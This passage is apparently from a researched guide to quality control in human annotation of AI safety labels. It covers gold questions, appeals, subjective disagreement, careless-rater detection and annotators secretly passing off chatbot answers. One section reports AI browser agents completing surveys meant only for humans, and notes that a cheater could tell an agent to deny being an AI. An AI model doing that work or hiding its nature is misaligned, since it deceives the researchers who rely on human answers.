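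Recording the guideline version with every label makes these errors much easier to find. Researchers can also give the same 20 items to annotators, reviewers and the quality team each week. If three researchers each spend two minutes per item agreeing on the answers, this takes two hours of their combined time. If the annotators' answers match the researchers' and the reviewers' don't, the reviewers are probably using a different version of the guidelines or have misunderstood a change.

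Review results often never reach the person who made the mistake. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, only 14% of workers said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some workers never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. One asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" Without an explanation, an annotator who marks polite refusals as harmful will probably keep doing so, and reviewers will have to keep correcting the same mistake.

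Bianet, a news site, published a similar account in 2026 from a freelancer who had worked on a project for a leading AI lab. She said that the grading rules kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Some team leaders had written "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues worried that they could lose the job over one badly rated task. This is only one project, but workers in that position have good reason to guess at an unclear item instead of reporting it. If they guess, the researchers don't learn that the guideline has a gap.

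Reviewers can be wrong too, so annotators need a way to appeal. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told the union's researchers that someone without that expertise had marked down their answer. Managers often advised workers to raise their average by completing more tasks, because handling an appeal took too much work. But appeals need not take much time. If reviewers change 3,000 labels a week and annotators appeal 5% of those changes, handling the 150 appeals at four minutes each takes ten hours. Appeals also help identify bad reviewers, since a reviewer whose decisions are overturned in half of appeals probably needs retraining.

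Finally, a vendor's own quality team may miss bad work, or may have reason to be lenient because the vendor wants the customer to accept the work. Futurism, citing a June 2025 investigation by the magazine *Inc.*, reported that low-quality contributors had flooded a Scale AI project for Google with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The project was supposed to employ experts, but internal documents described gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. The reporting doesn't establish how much of this reached Google, and Scale's checks may have removed some of it. A customer who sees only the finished batches can't tell whether the annotators are good or the reviewers are discarding large amounts of bad work. To check, researchers can ask for a small random sample of labels from before the vendor's review, with worker IDs, and compare it with the finished data.

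## What should be checked when careful annotators can disagree?

When a written policy gives a clear answer, researchers can test whether annotators know it. On contested cases, agreement with an answer key is a poor measure of quality, so researchers need other signs of care, such as whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about Irish people, and the model writes one about drinking. The answer key lists the joke as "harmless", but an Irish annotator marks it as harmful. This disagreement would lower the annotator's score if the joke were a gold question, and would count against the batch in an audit. The annotator made a mistake if the developer wanted to know whether the joke breaks a policy that allows mild teasing about nationality. But if the developer wanted to know whether the joke would offend people, the annotator may know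 better than the researchers.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labeling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. At one end, disagreement comes from mistakes and unclear instructions, and researchers should fix it. At the other, annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is worth recording. Safety work covers most of this spectrum, from factual questions about the toxin in old rice to personal judgments of the joke about drinking.

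### The case for testing agreement with the policy

A developer has to decide how its model will behave and explain that decision to users and regulators. If 200 annotators each apply their own idea of harm, the model learns from a mixture of rules that nobody chose or can inspect. Critics can read a written policy, object to it and get it changed. On this view, people from many backgrounds should help write the policy, and annotators should then apply it even where they disagree with it.

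Experts may also recognize dangers that most people miss. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes safety ratings that Google collected for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For 350 of these conversations, it compares the judgments of Google's trust and safety experts with those of a diverse group of US raters. On 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority of raters chose "safe". The reverse happened on only 4%. A developer who followed the majority would accept many conversations that its own experts consider unsafe. The experts also write Google's rating guidelines, so the comparison can't show which side judged the danger better.

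Many annotators see the job as applying someone else's rules. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine crowd workers about labeling hate speech. Most put the instructions ahead of their own opinions, partly because customers can refuse to pay for work they dislike. One worker believed customers were "not looking for my opinion". Another, with years of experience on the platform, thought customers were paying partly for his judgment.

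### The case for judgment from different groups

No policy settles every case. If a rule forbids "demeaning" jokes, the researchers have to decide which jokes are demeaning, and the answer key records their decisions. If the researchers don't recognize an insult, annotators who do will lose points.

Suppose 20 of a company's 200 annotators belong to a minority group, and five of the 20 gold questions contain an insult to that group that the researchers wrongly marked as harmless. If those annotators judge every item correctly, they will score 75%, and an 80% cutoff would remove them all. Agreement among the remaining 180 would probably rise, so the company's quality figures would improve even though it had lost the people most likely to notice the insult. Asking candidates which groups' slurs they recognize, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is little use if they are later removed for disagreeing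 with a faulty answer key.

Harvey and colleagues treat identity separately from error and ambiguity because the value of a label sometimes depends on who gave it. But how much identity matters varies a lot. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked 321 people to judge whether posts from six Reddit communities showed psychological distress. Members of the matching group who knew where the posts came from agreed with their group's combined label 82.3% of the time, compared with 80.5% for outsiders who didn't know the source.

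Some gaps are larger than that average. In a small random sample of posts from a veterans' forum, outsiders thought the writer was seeking support 86% of the time, compared with 63% for veterans. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing several communities. If the difference is real, a model trained on a key written by civilians would learn to offer help that many veterans hadn't asked for.

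### Political views and accuracy on misogynistic tweets

Hettiachchi and colleagues (2023) also tested whether annotators' attitudes predict their accuracy. They had 109 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label tweets directed at seven public figures. Two researchers had already labeled the tweets, and a third, an expert in anti-discrimination law, made the final decisions. Of the 140 tweets, 50 were hateful.

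Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. They then labeled another 15 using six options (five kinds of hate speech and "not hate speech") and answered questionnaires about their personality, morals and attitudes to women. "Accuracy" in the study means agreement with the researchers' labels.

| | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 39 | 23 | 47 |
| Accuracy with two options | 70.3% | 57.5% | 62.6% |
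| Accuracy with six options | 68.7% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Tweets marked as hate speech, six options | 45.4% | 62.1% | 68.1% |

An accuracy test would change the political makeup of the team. If the two-option scores in each group followed a bell curve, about 34% of left-leaning workers, 5% of those in the center and 21% of right-leaning workers would pass a 75% cutoff like OpenAI's. The left-leaning share would rise from 36% of candidates to about 54% of those who passed. These figures are rough because the real scores didn't fit a bell curve.

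The less accurate groups marked more tweets as hateful. Workers who scored higher on "benevolent sexism", which includes the belief that women need protection, also marked more tweets as hateful (correlation 0.48) and were less accurate (−0.47). Hostile sexism had a much weaker link with accuracy (−0.17). So in this study, the test would have mostly removed people who saw more misogyny than the expert did. Men and women were about equally accurate.

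Some of these differences may have come from guessing. Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.15 with two options, so agreement between workers was barely better than chance. Someone who marked every tweet "not hateful" would have been right about 64% of the time, which beats the average for workers in the center and on the right. The six options also made guessing look like a strong opinion, because picking one at random produces a hate speech label five times out of six. The researchers had excluded nine workers who failed attention checks, but people can pass those and still skim. The study is good evidence that a test like this changes who gets hired, but much weaker evidence about whether the people who fail have different values or are paying less attention.

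### Removing careless raters without using agreement

Aroyo and colleagues looked for careless raters without checking whether they agreed with anyone else. All 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers compared each rater's time with the median and looked for raters who had given every conversation the same label. They removed 19 raters (15%) after a manual review.

| Group | Raters before | Raters after | Share removed |
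|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26 | 21 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 17% |
| Women | 62 | 57 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 47 | 23% |

Removal rates were similar for four of the five ethnic groups, and no Latine raters were removed. Men were removed far more often than women. These numbers are encouraging, but a group can keep most of its members and still lose its most unusual opinions. For example, someone who sincerely believes chatbots should be free to say anything might choose "safe" 350 times and look just like someone clicking without reading. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

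These checks also miss people who work carefully but misread the task. Oesterling and colleagues found raters in this dataset who judged the user's words instead of the model's reply, and those raters may have spent plenty of time on each conversation.

Many teams instead use software to find people whose labels differ from everyone else's. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on DICES and on a survey of 207 crowd workers. The first averages each person's kappa with every other rater. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but penalizes people less for disagreeing about ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how often each person is guessing.

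Treating everyone in DICES as genuine would be correct for 104 of the 123 raters, or 85%. The methods did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% (two to five people), and CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method ever beat removing nobody. As the methods removed more people, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%, or at most nine people from a team of 200.

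All three methods caught simulated raters who answered at random, but the two based on agreement missed those who always gave the most common answer, because such raters often agree with the majority. Most of the real careless raters were hard to tell from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. For DICES, this last result is partly circular, because Aroyo and colleagues had removed people for repeating one answer.

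*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents software that lets each group of annotators have its own right answer. The software estimates the label that attentive members of each group would give each item, and how often each annotator ignores the item and guesses. In simulations with a 20% minority, its estimates of annotator quality correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

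The simulation made the problem easier because every attentive member of a group gave the same answer, whereas members of real groups sometimes disagree. If most Irish annotators objected to the joke about drinking, one who found it funny would get a lower quality estimate for that answer. The method also needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, and some people will reasonably prefer not to say.

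### How repeated items reveal guessing

A self-consistency check compares an annotator's answers to the same item shown twice. Annotators who think the joke is harmful can say so both times and pass, even if the researchers disagree. Liu and colleagues analyzed this check in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their simple model, an annotator judges some share of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest, and the company wants to estimate the careful share.

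It can do this by having an expert label the same items:

agreement with the expert = (1 + c × careful share) / 2

Here c measures how clear the choices are to both careful annotators and the expert. If p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A, and q is the probability that the expert does, then c is the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2). It equals 1 if everyone always agrees, and 0 if every choice is an even split.

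The company can also show the annotator some items twice:

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ) × careful share) / 2

A careful annotator contradicts their earlier answer on a fraction δ/2 of repeated items, so δ is 0 for someone who never changes an answer.

Both formulas give 50% for someone who always guesses. As the careful share rises, agreement rises faster in the formula with the larger multiplier, so repeated items are more informative when 1 − δ is greater than c. The advantage can be large, because the error in the best possible estimate is proportional to 1/(c√n) for n expert checks and 1/((1 − δ)√n) for n repeated items. Doubling the multiplier reduces the error about as much as checking four times as many items.

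Suppose 80% of careful annotators would choose the more popular answer to each item, and the expert has an 80% chance of choosing it too. Then c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. If careful people contradict themselves on 5% of repeated items, δ is 0.1 and 1 − δ is 0.9. The middle column of the next table is for a much clearer set of items, where both 80% figures become 98% and c rises to 0.92. The last two rows show how many items a company needs to tell two annotators apart with about a 5% chance of misjudging either one.

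| | Expert check, close calls | Expert check, clear items | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement if careful on 95% of items | 67.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Agreement if careful on 80% | 64.4% | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| Agreement if careful on 50% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Items needed to tell 95% from 80% | about 3,340 | about 190 | about 220 |
| Items needed to tell 95% from 50% | about 380 | about 30 | about 33 |

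On close calls, even a very careful annotator agrees with the expert only two-thirds of the time, so expert checks can easily miss someone who guesses on half the items. Checking 380 items for each of 200 annotators would also take more than 2,500 hours of expert time. Repeated items take no expert time. If each annotator saw 20 repeated items a week, collecting 33 would take less than two weeks and collecting 220 would take 11 weeks, and the company would pay about $2,000 a week for the extra labels. On clear items, expert checks work slightly better than repeated items, which is why gold questions work well there.

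This advantage depends on annotators having stable opinions. If each careful annotator instead wavered and picked the popular answer 80% of the time, they would match their own earlier answer only 68% of the time. That is no more often than they would match the expert, so repeated items would lose their advantage. One worker told Hettiachchi and colleagues that his mood could affect whether he marked a tweet as hate speech. Liu and colleagues assume that careful people rarely contradict themselves. A company should check this assumption by having a few trusted annotators label some close calls twice. The repeats should also come several days apart, because someone who remembers a careless first answer can give it again.

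### The annotator who always picks the longer answer

An annotator who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier choice every time, even without reading the answers. With δ at 0.1, the formula converts perfect self-agreement into a careful share of 111%, an impossible value that would make this annotator look fully careful. The formula fails because it assumes that careless people guess at random. Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that many of the careless raters who are easiest to identify follow a fixed habit instead.

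Weaker habits also raise self-consistency. The *SessionIntentBench* worker who favored option B sometimes chose the other three options. A worker who picked options in those proportions regardless of the question would match their own earlier answer about 59% of the time, compared with 25% for someone choosing evenly among the four options.

Swapping the order of the two answers when a question is repeated exposes annotators who always pick the first one, but not those who always pick the longer one. Software can count how often each annotator chooses the longer answer. A high count alone doesn't prove carelessness, because people often prefer more detail. Researchers can follow up with gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse, such as a friendly, detailed guide to reheating rice that is unsafe to eat. If the longer answer is wrong in half the gold questions, an annotator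 who always picks it will score 50%.

An annotator who consistently misreads the policy, for example by marking polite refusals as harmful, also passes the repeat test. Repeated items are therefore best for finding random guessing, and researchers still need gold questions that test specific rules in the policy.

### Practical remedies

Gold questions about the policy should have answers that follow directly from its wording. Before using them, researchers can show the answer key to people from the groups that the questions concern, and drop any question whose answer those people reasonably dispute. It also helps to ask "Does the policy forbid this?" and "Do you think it is harmful?" separately, and grade only the first. The Irish annotator could then answer "no" and "yes" without losing points, and the developer would learn that its policy allows jokes that some people find harmful. One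 worker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues said he would follow the instructions' definition of hate speech if they gave one, and use his own if they didn't.

Recording reasons helps researchers tell mistakes from honest disagreement. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, different but compatible answers, and subjective readings. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. It makes sense to ask for reasons soon after annotators label an item, while it is still on the screen, because people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they had never made.

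A company also needs enough annotators from the groups that face particular harms, and must send them the relevant items. If a group makes up 5% of the team and each item goes to three people at random, only about 14% of items will reach anyone from that group. If relevant items are sent to them instead, ten annotators who each produce 300 labels a week can give 1,500 items two labels each. Some of the benefit may come from context, which is cheaper to provide. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, newcomers who had browsed their group's forum for five to ten minutes agreed with its label about as often as regular users did. Recruiting annotators from these groups can also leave them reading insults about themselves all day. One worker in the hate speech interviews had to leave her computer every half hour, so companies should limit this work and let people decline it.

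Finally, researchers should keep each person's label, not just the majority vote. Under a majority vote, six to five and eleven to none both become "harmless", and nobody can later find out whether the five were careless or belonged to the group in the joke. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues that researchers need individual labels to separate errors from valid differences. It notes that even the experts who devised one rating scheme reached only low to moderate agreement when using it. Individual labels also let researchers look for groups they hadn't thought to ask about. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with each other, which could reveal a view shared by people from different backgrounds.

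Individual labels are more useful if several people judge the same item. Collecting four extra labels on 1,000 contested items would cost about $2,000 at two minutes per label. Researchers can then repeat some items with new annotators to see whether the same split returns. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study of nine data collections that were repeated at different times. The study attributed disagreement to the task's subjectivity when agreement was consistently low but the results were stable. If a joke divides two separate groups of annotators 70–30 each time, the disagreement is probably real. Splits close to 50–50 on almost every item could still come from guessing.

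## What do AI models change, as a way to cheat and as a way to check?

An annotator can now paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own, and most of the usual checks won't detect this. Developers can use similar models to check every label for a fraction of a cent each. This helps them find mistakes among thousands of labels, but it misses any mistake that the model also makes.

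### Why a chatbot passes the usual checks

An applicant can paste each entry test question into a chatbot, along with the guideline. A good chatbot will probably answer correctly that reheating doesn't make old rice safe and that a polite refusal to write a nasty limerick is harmless, so the applicant passes. Gold questions are no harder, because researchers choose ones with clear answers. An attention check states which option to pick, and the chatbot picks it. If the same item appears twice, the chatbot will usually give the same answer both times, which makes the applicant look careful.

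Agreement between annotators can even rise when several use the same chatbot, because they will give the same label on most items, including contested ones. If 20% of a team use it and each item goes to three people at random, at least two of the three labels will come from the chatbot on about 10% of items, making its answer the majority vote. If 40% use it, this happens on about 35% of items.

That answer may well be right on a question of fact. The developer loses more when it wants to know what people think. If the Irish annotator asks a chatbot whether the joke about drinking is offensive, the developer pays the human rate for an AI model's opinion. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, a human label cost about eight cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent.

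Some checks may favor AI models over people. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel advertisements by comparing them with longer descriptions. Each worker also got two attention checks with obvious errors. In one, the description was of a Dubai hotel, but the advertisement mentioned views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of workers passed the checks, although passing earned them a bonus. The AI models Gemma3 and o3-mini both passed.

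If 20% of a team used a model that always passed, and 24% of the others passed on their own, about half of those who passed would have used the model. The real share in this study is unknown, and some of the 24% may have used AI themselves. Passing also didn't mean the models were good at the job. o3-mini missed most of the errors in the ordinary items, though the few it marked were real.

Surveys face the same problem. *Public opinion trends in American society* reports that Westwood (2025), in *PNAS*, showed that a fairly basic AI bot could pass nearly all the commonly used filters. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these filters to catch inattention and misunderstanding, and adds that most research platforms do little to verify that a participant is human.

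### Copying, pasting and dinner with Leonardo da Vinci

Early evidence of AI use came from writing tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used AI models to summarize texts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use in an ordinary survey about drones and privacy, which 250 people took in July and August 2025. The survey page recorded keystrokes, copying, pasting and switches between browser tabs.

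A single copy or paste can be innocent, so the researchers looked for stronger signs of AI use. They suspected participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI.

| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
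| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five minutes | 49 | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27%, by a rougher method |

The gap between the platforms is very large, even though every participant had an approval rate above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group in the five-minute survey also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some people were working together or running several accounts. The differences within Prolific are too small to rule out chance. There were four suspects without the request not to use AI and none with it.

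Disabling copy and paste had a side effect on Mechanical Turk, where 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 14% left no keystroke record, possibly because they had tampered with the page's code. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it.

Suspects and other participants answered two open-ended questions differently. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. When asked for the shape of a red ball, suspects usually wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while others usually wrote "round" or "circle". Such questions take little effort to add, but they stop working once annotators know about them, and an honest annotator may also name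 Turing.

Suspects also did worse on a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood the survey. 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others, but three leading chatbots got it right when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Gold questions may therefore still catch annotators who use a chatbot for only part of the job.

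None of this shows for certain who used AI, because the researchers had no independent record. This kind of evidence is also harder to collect for safety labels, because an annotator who chooses answer A or answer B has nothing to paste, and can show the item to a chatbot with a screenshot, which leaves no copying event. Researchers could ask for a written reason on one item in 20, which would produce 3,000 short texts a week from 200 annotators. Reading them at 15 seconds each would take about 12 hours.

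AI agents that operate a web browser can remove even the need to paste. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three of them on the survey 270 times:

- Google's Gemini agent refused every time.
- Anthropic's Claude agent sometimes completed the ordinary survey, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers. It completed 18 of 30 surveys with pasting disabled, because it entered text in a different way.
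- Perplexity's agent completed seven of the 30 surveys that asked for human answers, but got stuck whenever pasting was disabled.

When the agents finished a survey, they nearly always said they were AI. It is therefore worth stating clearly that only humans may do the work, then asking annotators directly whether they are AI. But these results depend on the companies' current products, and a cheating annotator could tell an agent to lie.

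### Finding chatbot labels without any text

For multiple-choice labels, researchers can compare each annotator with both an AI model and the other annotators. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a score for this. Researchers first have a model label the items themselves. They then look only at items to which the model gave the same label, and check whether an annotator agrees with colleagues about which of those items are different. With two possible labels, the score is roughly:

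score = agreement on the same item − agreement on two different items

Suppose the model marks 100 answers harmless, but careful annotators think about 30 of them are harmful. Two careful annotators might agree on 88 of the 100. If researchers compare one annotator's label for one answer with the other's label for a different answer, the labels will match about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.88 − 0.58 = 0.30.

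An annotator who copies the model marks all 100 answers harmless. These labels match a careful colleague's 70% of the time when both rate the same answer, and also 70% of the time when they rate different answers, so copying the model scores 0, however often the labels match other people's.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the score by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the workers in a test copied GPT-4, while other cheaters answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On preference labels, an honest worker scored higher than a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the other methods. The other methods sometimes did worse than guessing, because workers who copy the same model agree with each other. The score's advantage was much smaller on toxicity labels (91% compared with 89%).

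The method works best when researchers use the same model as the cheaters, but they may not know which model that is. The tests used models that are now several generations old and counted all the original workers as honest. An annotator who sincerely agrees with the chatbot on nearly everything would also look like someone copying it.

An 85% success rate in such comparisons still leads to many false accusations. Suppose 20 of a company's 200 annotators copy a chatbot. If the scores of honest and cheating annotators followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that caught 16 of the 20 cheaters would also flag about 48 honest people, so three-quarters of those flagged would be innocent. A low score justifies looking at someone's work more closely, but it is far too weak as evidence to justify withholding pay.

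### Bans, surveillance and false accusations

Researchers often punish workers on weaker evidence than this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed AI use in their data. Respondents volunteered, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented.

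Of those 44, 28 treated an AI-like style as a sign of AI use, and 28 treated unusually fast work as one. Five used detection software, which is unreliable. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. But people who write formal English may sound like a chatbot, and fast workers may just be experienced. In Xu and Malkin's survey, participants suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Time-tracking software may therefore be better at finding people who click at random than at finding people who consult a chatbot.

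Rules against copying can also catch many people. Aquilina and colleagues banned AI in their study of psychological distress, blocked known browser agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied text during screening. If copying happened later, they removed the individual labels. Screening flagged 38% of the people who began the study. At that rate, a company would need about 323 candidates to keep 200, even if everyone else passed the test.

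*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them were surely using chatbots, but others may have copied a word to look it up. Xu and Malkin's stricter rules flagged only 8% of Prolific participants in their basic survey. The surveys were different, but a company that treats every copied word as cheating will accuse many more people than one that looks for a repeated pattern.

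Platforms offer some screening. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", according to the same paper. An identity check can confirm who opened an account, but not who is answering the questions or what help they are using. Velutharambath and colleagues note that Prolific also lets researchers turn on a check for AI use in written answers. This check does little for tasks in which annotators only click on labels.

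Xu and Malkin suggest two more intrusive measures, screen recording as a last resort and locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. Recording 200 annotators who each work ten hours a week would produce 2,000 hours of video a week. Three researchers could watch only a tiny part of it, so the recordings would mainly be useful as a deterrent or as evidence in a dispute. They would also capture private messages and anything else on the screen.

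Video interviews are easier to justify. A 15-minute call with each of 200 annotators would take 50 hours. The annotator could show identification, share their screen, label a few new items and explain their choices. This would expose someone who had paid a friend to take the entry test, or who couldn't do the work without a chatbot. It wouldn't show whether a capable annotator used a chatbot later. After the first round, calling five people with suspicious results each week would take little more than an hour.

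Annotators deserve to know in advance what a company records and why. If a check flags someone, researchers should pause the person's work, ask for an explanation, and have them label some items on a call. Researchers should still pay for finished work unless there is strong evidence of cheating. Otherwise, a person who copied a sentence into a translation tool could lose a week's wages.

It may be better to allow some AI use openly. About half of the respondents who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use named a situation in which limited AI help was fine, such as correcting grammar. For safety labels, a company could let annotators use a search engine or chatbot to look up facts, such as the toxin in old rice, but not to decide preferences. Annotators would then have no reason to hide that they had looked something up.

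### Human-only and human-plus-model curation

Skywork AI let annotators consult search engines and chatbots when they checked existing preference labels for its family of reward models (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and ask an AI model to run any code they were judging, but they could not leave the whole decision to a model.

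The researchers trained reward models on the checked labels and averaged each model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The starting model scored 71.0. Having other AI models check more labels without human help raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI models similar examples that people had already labeled added another 0.9 points.

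But the people in that comparison had AI help. A separate experiment shows how much this mattered:

| What annotators had when checking labels | Average score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, before the new labels | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and a detailed procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

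People working without help gained only 0.4 points. Each version of the task used a different set of labels, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. Both the unaided gain and the difference between unaided people and AI models alone are therefore too small to distinguish from noise. The best result came from people who had both tools and a clear procedure, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the procedure.

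The experiment measured the benchmark scores of the finished reward models, so it didn't directly compare how many wrong labels each method found. It also combined safety with other subjects in a single average and didn't compare the methods at equal cost. Newer AI models might do better on their own than the ones in this 2025 study. Still, the results are a good reason to give annotators useful tools instead of banning every tool that could help them cheat.

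### Human labels compared with model labels

Hakimi and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace people altogether as the source of training labels. They trained small classifiers to recognize hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowd workers, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5 (an Alibaba model that anyone can download). They tested every classifier on comments that several people had labeled. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hostile and non-hostile comments, so a classifier can't score well by ignoring the rarer kind of comment.

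| Source of training labels | Comments | Labeling cost | Macro-F1 of the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 25,000 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | own hardware | 0.692–0.724 |
| Qwen3.5 | about 25,000 | own hardware | 0.724–0.748 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as the crowd workers' when both covered the same number of comments. Its labels for all 25,000 comments produced a better classifier in three of the four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. Using a model also spares people from reading thousands of hostile comments.

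The human labels were a fairly weak baseline, however, because only one crowd worker had labeled each training comment and the workers often disagreed. The researchers had also used an earlier set of GPT-5.2 labels to choose which comments people would judge, and a different selection might have changed the scores.

The wording of the questions affected the model's labels as well as people's. When GPT-5.2 answered one broad question about hostility, it marked 30% of all comments as hostile. When it answered the two narrower questions given to the crowd workers, it marked 22%. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the share fell from 62% to 34%, close to the human rate. An unclear guideline can therefore produce bad labels from both annotators and the model that checks them.

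Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a stated confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen's. A moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to people would miss more of the errors made by a classifier trained on model labels.

The researchers still judged all the classifiers against human labels. Without those labels, they couldn't have known whether GPT-5.2 was accurate or where it failed. A company that replaces its annotators with a model therefore still needs high-quality human labels to test that model.

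### Using a model to decide what people check

A model may be most useful to a team of three researchers for choosing which labels to read. The model labels every item separately, and software flags the items where its label differs from the annotator's.

Suppose annotators and the model each label 90% of 60,000 two-option items correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 10,800 items, and the annotator will be wrong on half of those. Researchers who read 600 of these disagreements will find about 300 annotator mistakes, compared with about 60 in a random sample of 600 items. At the TikTok study's prices, labeling all 60,000 items with the model would cost about $65, though long safety conversations would cost more than short comments.

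A model can also check facts. If an annotator prefers the friendly advice about reheating rice, the model can flag the claim about the toxin and link to a food safety agency. A reviewer can settle the matter in a minute by following the link, without knowing anything about food poisoning. The reviewer does need to open it, because models can produce bad reasons that sound confident. In the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did and often gave nonsensical reasons. That model is now old, but any model that raises too many false alarms will waste reviewers' time.

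Letting a classifier choose the items for people to label is less reliably useful. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of picking the most informative comments, including picking those the classifier was least certain about, and none was reliably better than picking at random. An AI model had already filtered out most irrelevant comments, which may have left little room for improvement.

### Mistakes that the model shares

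Comparing annotators' labels with a model's doesn't catch the mistakes they share. Both are 90% accurate throughout the next table, but in the last column the model repeats half of the annotators' mistakes.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half the annotators' mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which they disagree | 10,800 | 6,000 |
| Annotator mistakes among these | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Annotator mistakes that nobody flags | 600 | 3,000 |

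In the second situation, annotators and the model agree 90% of the time instead of 82%, but five times as many mistakes go undetected. A rise in agreement with the model can therefore mean that annotators have improved, that they share more of its mistakes, or that more of them are copying it.

Models do share mistakes with each other. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both marked comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points across four versions of the setup. Using Qwen3.5 to check GPT-5.2's labels would mostly have confirmed the error. The error had a negligible effect on the classifiers' overall scores, so researchers who looked only at averages would have missed it.

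Using two models does help with other mistakes. On 22 comments that rejected immigrants in vague or metaphorical terms, GPT-5.2 matched the human rate, while Qwen's rate was 36 percentage points higher. If comments on which the two models disagreed had been sent to a person, many of these would have been reviewed.

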